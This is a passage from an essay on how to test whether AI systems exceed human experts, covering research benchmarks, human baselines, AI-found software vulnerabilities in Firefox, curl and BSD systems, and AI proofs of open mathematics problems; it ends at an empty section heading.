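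Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with directly relevant experience, many from leading AI companies and universities, and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand. At least two people attempted every problem, and the best attempt became the human standard. Each model had six runs per problem, and its score is their average. Comparing the best human attempt with a model's average favors the humans, which is the reverse of the usual bias. If a model were exactly as good as the experts, and three of them had attempted a problem, a single run of the model would beat the best of the three only one time in four.

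The compute multiplier in the table shows how much more efficiently a model used its experiments than the best human attempt did. A multiplier of 2 means the model reached the same result in half the computing time. The final score compares end results regardless of efficiency, on a scale where a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the best human attempt gets 1. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

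| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Best human attempt | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 (0.71–1.15) |

Opus 5.5 beat the human standard on both measures, while the intervals for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra include a tie. Its lead is much larger in efficiency than in the quality of its final results. Efficiency has also improved faster recently. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, after years of doubling every 14 months. The final score has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. Models have recently become much quicker at matching experts' results, but have surpassed those results more slowly.

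A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, mostly in wages. The expert's budget would have paid for about 32 runs of the model, so the model's cost advantage is much greater than it appears in the table. On the four problems for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted results against spending, Opus 5.5 was ahead of the experts at every observed budget. It had no expenditure horizon on those problems, unlike the agents that METR tested on NanoGPT.

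TasteVal also checked the submissions for new ideas. A model with web access sorted 540 of the models' submissions by how far they departed from published methods, and none contained a component missing from the literature. Neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs, or any of the human submissions. Most of the people's work combined existing methods, while 20% of it tuned a standard recipe and 8% changed a method's structure. Inventing something may be a bad strategy with only 40 hours and one processor, in which case TasteVal can't show whether the models are capable of it.

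The people worked better in some respects. The strongest of them first measured how much a result varied when they repeated an experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The test may also have held the people back. The system rejected 5.6 of their experiment descriptions per attempt, mostly for being too vague, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. The people's rejections fell by 69% between the first ten hours of computing and the last ten, which suggests that they were still learning how to instruct the Coder when the test began. Rejected experiments used no computing time, so the effect is probably small.

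The clear scoring helped the models by an unknown amount. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Opus 5.0, and its compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. No people attempted the problems with the scoring method hidden, so human performance might have fallen just as much.

TasteVal is good evidence that a model can outdo the best of two or three well-qualified people, each working alone for about 67 hours. The best of three draws from a normal distribution is, on average, only about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the field's best researchers are probably considerably better than the people the model beat, and a team of them better still. Given this, the lack of new ideas and the small lead in final quality, parallelized expertise describes Opus 5.5's performance better than superhuman skill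 does.

### What to report about a baseline

Readers can judge TasteVal this way only because Jaffe and Sherburn published the details, which companies often don't do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts. It cites a complaint by Wei and colleagues (2025) that developers sometimes describe a model as "above human average" without saying how expert the humans were. McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would extend easily to cybersecurity.

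Under STREAM, a developer that uses a human baseline should describe the participants and how it recruited them, give statistics on their performance, explain how their test differed from the model's, and say how it got them to perform at their best. A developer without a baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical and offer another point of comparison. Developers should also report the number of model runs, a measure of uncertainty, and representative results such as the mean and maximum. Reporting these details would reveal a comparison of ten attempts with one. Following the standard would also have meant explaining when the clock started and stopped for the people who competed with CAI, and saying whether anyone had actually spent 12 hours on AISI's puzzle.

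STREAM grades how a test is reported, not how good the test is. A company could compare its model with three undergraduates instead of experts, describe them accurately and satisfy every item on the list. STREAM also calls for developers to state what result would prove their conclusion wrong and whether they committed to that in advance, which is harder to do with a weak baseline.

### A baseline that could show superhuman skill

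Matched budgets make a comparison of efficiency fair. A test for superhuman skill should instead give the human experts every advantage the evaluator can provide, because the definition allows them ample time, tools and colleagues.

An evaluator could build ten hardened networks like Zero Energy, each with a goal that a script can check and no planted attack route. The model attempts each network ten times, and a network counts only if at least eight runs succeed, which rules out lucky results. Suppose all ten qualify. Three teams of four specialists, chosen for their record of breaking into similar systems, then attack each network with the same starting access as the model. They may use any tools, including older AI models, but not the model under test or equally capable ones.

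Each team works full-time for six weeks. Markers inside the network record each team's progress, and a team that is still advancing at the end gets more time. A large prize for each network gives people a reason to keep trying. Two further networks, which other specialists have already broken into, serve as a control. If most teams fail on those too, something is wrong with the recruitment, the pay or the set-up, and failures on the other ten are only weak evidence that experts can't break into them.

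With 36 teams and wages of $150 an hour, the human side would cost about $5.2 million before prizes. The model's 100 runs would cost $16,800 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. The expense of the human side is the main reason not to expect such tests to become routine.

If any team succeeded, the time it took would show roughly how many experts the model replaces on that network. If all 30 teams failed, three on each of the ten networks, their average chance of success would be unlikely to be above about 10%. The evidence about any single network would be much weaker, since three teams that each had a 50% chance of success would all fail one time in eight.

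The evaluator could then give the unsuccessful teams a hint, such as which service the model attacked first. Teams that then finish within days had the skill to carry out the attack and only needed to know where to look, which more people might have found by searching. If teams still cannot finish after seeing half of the model's route, more people would probably not have helped.

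## Bug hunts in real software and how novelty is judged

Hiring enough specialists to test whether people can match a model on hardened networks would cost millions. For some software, though, people have already done much of the work. Browsers, operating systems and a few widely used libraries have had years of audits, automated tests and rewards for reporting flaws. All these efforts missed any flaw a model now finds there, although nobody recorded how hard people had looked at any particular line of code.

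### 271 flaws in Firefox

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and open-source projects access to the model, with up to $100 million in usage credits. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the aim was to let defenders secure the most important software before similar models became widely available.

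Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was one of the participants. It had already fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox after searching it with an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that with an early version of Mythos Preview, the company fixed 271 in a single release.

Until then, Mozilla's automated testing had relied largely on fuzzing, which means running a program on many random inputs to see if it crashes. Fuzzing covers some parts of a browser poorly. Elite researchers find what it misses by reading and reasoning about the source code, but there are few of them and the work is slow. Mozilla has studied such researchers' reports for years and judges Mythos Preview "every bit as capable". It has found no kind or complexity of flaw that people can find and the model can't. It also hasn't seen the model find a flaw that an elite researcher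 couldn't have found.

If Mozilla is right, this is parallelized expertise almost by definition.

Mozilla does not expect future models to find flaws that people could not understand. It says Firefox is complex but not "arbitrarily complex", because engineers designed it in modules so that people could reason about whether the code is correct. But understanding a flaw is easier than finding it, just as a student can check a proof that only a great mathematician could find. Attacks on browsers also often combine flaws in different modules. A program with 100 modules has 4,950 pairs of modules and 161,700 groups of three, so people may understand every module and still never consider the combination that matters.

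Mozilla adds in a footnote that code may begin to outgrow human comprehension as AI writes more of it, and that flaws could then become more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them. It wants critical software to stay readable for this reason. AI can already produce code faster than people can read it. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (November 2026), curl's lead developer, Stenberg, described a project in which agents turned curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks, or about 15,000 lines a day. If experts cannot follow a program, a model may find flaws in it that they can't, even if the model is no more skilled than before.

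### One flaw in curl

curl is a tool for transferring data over the internet, with more than 20 billion installations. In May 2026, its maintainers received a report from someone who had used Mythos Preview to search its 178,000 lines of code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team dismissed three as false alarms, classed one as an ordinary bug and accepted one, of low severity. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found flaws of a more advanced kind than earlier tools had, and called the excitement about it "primarily marketing".

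Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI scanners had prompted 200 to 300 fixes to curl, including fixes for perhaps a dozen vulnerabilities, which removed the easiest flaws and made the search harder. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems to test them), adds that curl does much less than a browser or an operating system, which gives an attacker fewer ways in.

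Even so, many flaws remained. Fort notes in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that curl confirmed another 12 vulnerabilities after the Mythos scan. By November, the total for 2026 was 81. That month, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg says the team confirmed five, all low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The change recommended in one report would have created the flaw the report described. The team had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, so it might have accepted more of the 45 in the spring.

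The single finding in May therefore doesn't show that curl was nearly free of flaws or that Mythos Preview had reached its limit. It came from one scan, and Stenberg never learned how much computing the scan used. Mozilla also doesn't say how much searching went into finding the 22 Firefox flaws or the 271, so the twelvefold rise doesn't show that skill rose twelvefold.

Reports from both curl and Firefox describe AI tools finding known kinds of flaw. Stenberg says the tools find new instances of established errors, and he has not seen any of them report a new kind of vulnerability.

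### Giving other models the same code

Anthropic described a few of Mythos Preview's discoveries in detail, including a flaw in each of the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD. The FreeBSD flaw is a textbook error: the program copies part of a network message into a space that may be too small for it. The OpenBSD flaw is subtler. The program doesn't check one end of a range of numbers, which is normally harmless. But an extreme value makes the computer's arithmetic wrap around, so a single number passes two tests that should be impossible to pass together, and the machine crashes.

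Fort founded AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models only the function that contained each flaw. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, spotted the FreeBSD flaw. On the OpenBSD function, only GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole problem, and Kimi K2 got part of the way. Even this task was easier than finding the flaw unaided because, as *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out, the prompt included an instruction to consider what happens when the numbers wrap around.

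A reader then asked whether the models could tell when the FreeBSD flaw was fixed. Fort gave the repaired function to seven of the models, most of them three times, and they still reported a flaw in 13 of the 19 runs. Three models reported a flaw every time on both the broken and the repaired version, so their reports did not distinguish the two. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in every run.

False alarms matter much more when a model searches a whole program. Suppose one function in 10,000 contains a serious flaw, and a model always flags it but also flags 10% of the sound functions. Someone would have to check about 1,000 false alarms to find the one real flaw.

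Fort answers that a good system around the model can choose where to look and check the results, so the model itself matters less. *System Over Model, Tested* offers some support, reporting that he later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw for under $100 using a small OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-nano, and a published set of tools. He has not claimed to have done the same for the OpenBSD flaw, according to the penetration tester's review.

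Semgrep, which also sells tools for scanning code, ran a harder version of Fort's test, described in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability, with eight attempts per model. No model fully explained either flaw, though GPT-5.4 identified the right FreeBSD function and part of the problem in two attempts. Opus 4.6 mentioned that function in seven attempts, but only after naming something else.

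When Semgrep supplied only the faulty function, the same models did much better. Opus 4.6 had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts, but now identified at least two of its three parts in all eight. On the FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4 went from two partial successes to eight. Each comparison used the same model and flaw, so the improvement came from knowing where to look.

Semgrep's result is good evidence that recognising a flaw in the right function is much easier than finding it in a file. It is weaker evidence that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, because Semgrep did not run Mythos Preview for comparison and eight failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 31%. Anthropic found the OpenBSD flaw over about a thousand runs. In an experiment by the hacker LiveOverflow, mentioned in the penetration tester's review, small models found the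 same flaws as large ones when they had several attempts, although he didn't count the false alarms.

### Better at exploiting than at finding

In June 2026, Epoch AI gathered the public evidence on whether Mythos Preview was a leap forward. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index and compared new models with the trend since early 2025. In April, Mythos Preview reached a level that the trend would have reached in about November, which put it about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

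Epoch AI found no comparable test of discovering flaws in source code that the best models hadn't already saturated, so it looked at how many flaws organisations reported. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for much more searching. The May count was 3.6 times the 2025 level, so if the organisations had also searched 3.6 times as much, and discoveries rose in proportion, an older model could have produced the same increase. Epoch AI therefore considers the gain in discovery unclear, and thinks Mythos Preview's advantage there probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

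Two of Anthropic's tests come closer to holding effort constant. In one, Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded the worst crash it could cause. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595. In the most severe grade, which means complete control of the program, Opus 4.6 had none and Mythos Preview had ten. In the other test, the models tried to exploit known Firefox flaws without some of the browser's usual protections. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181 when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment.

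The newer model found roughly twice as many ways to crash a program with the same number of runs, but its advantage at exploiting flaws was many times larger. The models' budgets may still have differed, since one may use more tokens per run than the other.

Outside companies saw a similar pattern. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a search of more than fifty of the company's own code repositories. Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into one serious exploit, while other leading models running in the same system found a fair number of the same flaws but usually stopped before combining them into an attack. There is also some evidence of a larger gain in discovery. In a comparison by XBOW, which *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* summarises, Mythos Preview did substantially better than GPT-5.5 at finding flaws in websites when both models could read the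 code but not probe the live site.

All these results compare one model with another. To compare a model's discoveries with those of good researchers, we also need to look at what was new about each discovery.

### A scale of novelty

A discovery in software security can be new in at least four ways. It can be a new instance of a known type of flaw, a new chain of known techniques, a new type of flaw, or a new principle that changes what people think an attack can do.

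| What is new | Example from human research | Discoveries by models |
|---|---|---|
| An instance of a known type | Most reported vulnerabilities | The FreeBSD flaw; the Firefox and curl flaws, by their maintainers' accounts |
| A chain of known techniques | Most sophisticated browser attacks | Mythos Preview's attacks on Linux and browsers; GPT-5.2's seven-call chain in Heelan's experiment |
| A type of flaw | Format-string flaws, around 2000 | None known from these searches |
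| A principle | Spectre, 2018 | None known from these searches |

A format-string flaw lets a user's text act as instructions to the part of a program that formats output. Once researchers recognised this kind of flaw, they found it in many programs written years earlier. Spectre showed that processors could leak secrets through work they do in advance and then discard, so a program with no ordinary coding mistakes could still be open to attack.

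The OpenBSD flaw is hard to place between a new instance and a new chain because it combines familiar mistakes within one small piece of code. Carlini and colleagues also report serious flaws in widely used cryptography libraries, which are new instances because they come from mistakes in the code. The mathematical weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 may belong higher on the scale.

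The exploit chains are the most impressive discoveries so far. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen examples in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four flaws to take control of Linux, and one browser attack that used four. They say the techniques were well understood, and only the flaws and the ways of combining them were new. They add that most human exploit writers don't invent techniques either.

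Fort, who doubts that models need to be this good to find flaws, also thinks Mythos Preview stands out for its chains. Its attack on FreeBSD was too long for the available space, so it split the attack across several messages. When he told the cheap models about the problem, none thought of this solution. Several suggested others, but he didn't test them.

The scale measures how new a discovery is, not how hard it was to make. People discovered format-string flaws and Spectre, so a model that made a discovery of that kind would not necessarily have superhuman skill. But a very difficult chain could require superhuman skill even if every step were familiar, just as chess programs beat every human player using only the ordinary moves. Mythos Preview's known chains do not seem to be that difficult. Carlini and colleagues report that professional testers expected to need weeks for exploits the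 model wrote in hours, so the testers evidently thought they could write them.

The public examples may also understate what the model can do. When Carlini and colleagues published their account, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, and Anthropic was keeping the rest secret. The researchers say they could describe only the simplest of the model's exploits for new flaws.

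### "Could have been found"

Mozilla had already seen the flaws when it stated that an elite researcher could have found every one of them. Anyone who reads a report of a flaw already knows which of the program's many functions to look at, which lines matter and what goes wrong, so they don't have to do the search, which may have been the hardest part.

Semgrep's experiment suggests how much this knowledge helps. Just telling Opus 4.6 which function to read took it from no successes to identifying most of the OpenBSD problem every time. A human expert with a full report has a much bigger advantage. If we had only the tests on the isolated function, we might easily conclude that Opus 4.6 could have found the flaw by itself.

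Hindsight also makes a discovery look cheaper than it was. According to Carlini and colleagues, the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but they could not have known in advance which run would succeed. The thousand runs together cost just under $20,000, about 400 times as much, and produced several dozen other findings.

Mozilla may still be right, since its staff have read many reports by elite researchers and probably have a good sense of what they find. But the staff are comparing finished reports, and two flaws that look equally difficult there may have taken very different amounts of searching. To know whether experts could have found a flaw, someone would have to give experts the program without telling them where the flaw is.

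### Old flaws and neglected code

A flaw can survive for decades because it is hard to see or because nobody looked, so its age alone doesn't show how hard it was to find. News reports often cite age as a sign of difficulty, as with the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw and the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw.

Suppose that each skilled person who examines a piece of code has a 5% chance of noticing a flaw in it. The flaw will survive ten examinations about 60% of the time, but a hundred only 0.6% of the time. The number of careful examinations matters, and a flaw's age is a poor guide to that number. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay by a former professional vulnerability researcher, argues that elite researchers' attention has always been scarce and has gone mostly to valuable, prestigious targets such as browsers. Important parts of less glamorous software may never have had even basic automated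 testing.

The FreeBSD flaw looks like a case of neglect. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN* records that the Anthropic researcher who reported the flaw was almost certain it was real but felt uneasy, because it seemed so simple that somebody would have caught it. Carlini and colleagues draw a similar lesson, that models can search every important file, including those that people skip because they assume someone else has checked them. This broader coverage is a benefit of having many copies.

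Their best evidence of difficulty is a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that decodes video. FFmpeg used the number 65,535 to mean "nothing here", but a very unusual video could make a real count reach the same number. Researchers have tested FFmpeg with fuzzers so heavily that whole papers describe how to do it, and none of those tests found the flaw. But a fuzzer is unlikely to produce such a video by chance, and nobody knows how many people had carefully read the faulty code. Finding the flaw is good evidence that a model can find what fuzzers miss, but weaker evidence that it can find what a careful human reader would miss.

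Reporting only the oldest discoveries also exaggerates the importance of age. If a search turns up thousands of flaws, the oldest will probably be very old, even if most were recent and easy to find.

### Memory and discovery

Carlini and colleagues prefer to test models on unknown flaws, which have no published solutions that a model could have memorized. In a few cases, Mythos Preview referred to published instructions when they asked it to exploit some old Linux flaws.

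An unknown flaw can still closely resemble a known one. In September 2007, Zero Day Initiative's *Multiple Kerberos Implementations Authentication Context Stack Overflow Vulnerability* (2007) described a flaw in Kerberos, a system for proving identity over a network. A function in MIT's version copied data from a message into a space that was too small, and an earlier check stopped only messages longer than 400 bytes. Almost the same description fits the FreeBSD flaw. In *rpcsec_gss*, FreeBSD's note on its fix, the developer markj (2026) says that the function copied a message of up to 400 bytes without checking that there was enough room. The two functions also have nearly the same name. According to Anthropic, the faulty FreeBSD code dates from November 2008, more than a year after the Kerberos warning.

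Mythos Preview may have remembered the older flaw, or it may have worked out the mistake from the code alone, which is not hard for such a simple error. But a person who had read the 2007 warning and looked for similar code could also have found the new flaw, without deep insight into FreeBSD. The discovery was real and useful, because nobody had reported the flaw before. As evidence of skill, it shows that the model can recognise a known mistake in a new place.

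Human experts also routinely find new flaws by looking for ones similar to those already known. A model that can draw on more reports than any expert has an advantage only in breadth. To measure what a model can do beyond this, evaluators could search the public record for the known flaw most similar to each one the model discovers, then count the discoveries that have no close match.

### Would anyone recognise a new type of flaw?

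Mozilla and Stenberg both report seeing no new types of flaw, but there are three reasons to be cautious about drawing conclusions from this.

Few of the flaws that people find are of a new type, so we should expect the same of the flaws a model finds. If one flaw in a thousand were of a new type, there would be a 76% chance that the 271 flaws found in Firefox included none.

The searches also favour known types of flaw. Cloudflare's system gives each searching agent one class of attack to look for, such as tricking a program into running commands. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because an automatic tool can confirm them almost perfectly. If evaluators tell a model which kinds of flaw to look for, and accept only results that a tool built for those kinds can confirm, the results will mostly be flaws of those kinds.

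Finally, an expert may mistake something new for something known. Almost any flaw looks familiar if the category is broad enough, and "the program failed to check its input" covers a large share of all the flaws ever reported. An expert may also call something new because they haven't seen it before. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* reports an unnamed leading researcher's view that models are producing variations on settled science, while many of the best techniques have never appeared in print. In Mythos Preview's transcripts, Lee found a possible exception, the exploit method that he and a colleague had discussed only in private. Another expert might have called the method entirely new, or missed it.

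### How to measure novelty better

Blind rating would help with several of these problems. An evaluator could mix 100 flaws found by a model with 100 that people found before AI tools became common. All the reports would be rewritten in the same style, because AI reports are easy to recognise from their length, as Stenberg has noted. Experts would then rate how new each flaw is and estimate how long a skilled researcher would need to find it, given only the program. For some of the human discoveries, the evaluator would know how long the search actually took and could correct the experts' estimates. If the model's flaws received the same ratings as the people's, that would support Mozilla's judgement with much less room for bias.

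Blind raters still see the flaw, so hindsight can still bias their judgment. An evaluator could remove this bias by asking expert teams to search the same programs while maintainers prepare the fixes, without telling the teams what the model had found. For flaws it cannot yet describe, Anthropic already publishes a digital fingerprint of the report. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw but lets Anthropic prove later that it had the report on that date. Flaws that several good teams missed would be worth studying for signs of superhuman skill. The teams would have to be trustworthy and the search would have to be short, because nobody should delay a fix for an experiment.

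Equal-budget reruns would settle much of the argument about discovery. An evaluator would have Opus 4.6 search the same version of OpenBSD as Mythos Preview, with the same tools, the same instructions and $20,000. Opus 4.6 finished training before the flaw became public, so it could not find the flaw from memory. If it failed, the evaluator could try again with $200,000. Success at either budget would suggest that Mythos Preview's advantage was efficiency, while failure at both would suggest that it was depth. The evaluator should repeat this on many flaws and count false alarms as well as successes, because a model that flagged all the code would catch every real flaw without telling them apart from sound code.

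Evaluators could look for new types of flaw by spending part of the budget on searches that aren't limited to a specified class of attack, and by having people read the odd results that automatic checks reject. They could also ask leading researchers to deposit descriptions of their unpublished techniques with a neutral organisation. A model that independently produced one of those techniques could not have learned it from a published source. A working technique that was new to all of the researchers would be a much better candidate for superhuman skill than another few hundred flaws in Firefox.

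## Results that experts had sought and not found

When good researchers have worked on a problem for decades without solving it, their failure gives evaluators an expert baseline without recruiting or paying anyone. These researchers also had ample time, tools and colleagues, as the definition of superhuman skill requires of the human experts. A machine that solves the problem has outperformed everyone who tried.

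Experts' failure to solve a problem does not show that people could never solve it. Mathematicians failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles did it in the 1990s. Wiles was not superhuman, so a machine that had proved the theorem a year before him might not have been either.

### What games can show

Researchers first measured superhuman performance in games. In chess or Go, the opponent sets the difficulty, so nobody has to know the best move in advance and the test has no built-in ceiling. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, a lead of D points gives the stronger player this expected score, counting a draw as half a win:

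expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A program rated 400 points above the world champion should score about 91% against the champion, and one rated 800 points above should score about 99%. Once a program wins almost every game against people, testers can no longer tell from those games how far ahead it is. They then play it against slightly weaker programs, and play those against still weaker ones, until the chain reaches human level.

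A chess rating doesn't show why one player is stronger than another. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second, and much of its strength came from that speed. One way to look for skill beyond speed is to see whether people can learn from the machine and then play better without it.

Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, did this for Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. The researchers analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move by using a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. This took 58 billion simulated game patterns, about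 10,000 per move. They counted a move as novel if it had not appeared before in their records.

Professional players made significantly better moves after superhuman programs arrived. They also played novel moves more often, and novelty became associated with higher quality. The players lacked the programs' speed, so whatever they had learned must have been usable at human speed, yet generations of full-time professionals had not found it. The evidence is imperfect because a program may overrate moves that resemble its own, and players may have memorized some good moves without understanding them.

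Schut and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess. They searched its internal calculations for concepts that appeared in its games but not in human ones. Four top grandmasters tried positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions. All four improved, but with so few players, practice could explain part of the gain.

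Both studies suggest that experts can understand and use ideas they had failed to find. So when an expert follows a machine's result easily, as Mozilla's staff did with the flaws in Firefox, that is not good evidence against superhuman skill.

### From small improvements to famous problems

Mathematicians have compared recent AI results with both of these games. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster on OpenAI's September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow: "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment." *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) instead suggests AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee, which astonished professionals. Deep Blue is the better comparison if the AI systems succeeded by searching more, and Move 37 is better if they produced ideas that people would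 not have had.

Earlier results were easier to classify. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Gómez-Serrano and colleagues used the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the improvements in a few months, so they are an example of parallelized expertise.

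In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the result came from a straightforward query to a chatbot and that experts called the method "clever" and "elegant". It was the first AI proof good enough for the top mathematics journal.

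Then, on 6 October, OpenAI published results on hundreds of open problems at once. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372, out of about 4,000 that the model had tried. OpenAI said it had fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. For 42%, it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

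These results took surprisingly little computing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent. In AISI's security tests, millions of tokens corresponded to hours of skilled human work. If that is even roughly true in mathematics, a long search can't explain a typical result.

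The search was broad, however. If the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI paid for about 11 attempts per published result and 17 per full solution, or between $1,700 and $17,000 for each problem fully solved. That is still cheap, but at that rate the model failed far more often than it succeeded.

The most important October result shows how hard it is to judge originality. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip, and mathematicians had been able to exclude them only from a narrowing sliver of it. The model proved in 199 pages that none has a real part above 7/8.

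Leech and colleagues quote one verdict on the proof's originality, "nothing much", and note that the paper describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible, though it also proves a new sieve (a tool for counting primes). They also quote the number theorist Calegari, who called the result one that "no one ever imagined would be proved" without the Riemann hypothesis itself. A proof can therefore use mostly familiar parts that no expert expected anyone to be able to combine. OpenAI says this proof did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took much more than three hours of computing.

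### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the much stronger claim that all these zeros lie exactly on the centre line of the strip. In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt it. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line, improving on a longstanding result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved".

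On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had produced with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the method. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, a simpler setting. One of those proofs, by Stepanov, counts how many times a function vanishes at the same point. This requires something like differentiation, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The new proof imitates differentiation with a long chain of theta lifts, an established operation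 that turns one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

Alpöge played a large part. His plan was to combine two very different ideas that already worked together in a simplified "toy" problem, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. So the proof drew on an expert's direction and another company's published work, as well as Claude's ability.

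The proof seems to combine known techniques in a new way, although Alpöge describes some of the ideas in the toy problem as new. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao writes that on first analysis the proof appears to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large project that connects number theory with the study of symmetry. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio similarly had the impression that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

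A new combination may be what people had failed to find. Williams quotes Tao's remark from March that mathematicians prize the hypothesis partly because proving it would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Most software exploits are also new combinations, but no software expert had spent a career looking for a particular one.

Specialists may need years to settle the question, because Alpöge released no readable paper. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, though Alpöge expects most of them to be unnecessary. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof must give people insight. The proof is correct, so it counts as a success for measuring ability, whether or not they are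 right about mathematics. The lack of insight matters here because experts can't yet tell which steps were hard.

Claude's result can also be compared with a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the hypothesis for more than a decade, wrote without AI. A colleague posted the draft within hours of Alpöge's announcement, and about eight hours later added that readers using AI models had found problems in it. If Masullo or others can repair it without help from AI, they will have shown that people could prove the hypothesis on their own and that Claude only reached the result earlier.

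### Two problems in optimization

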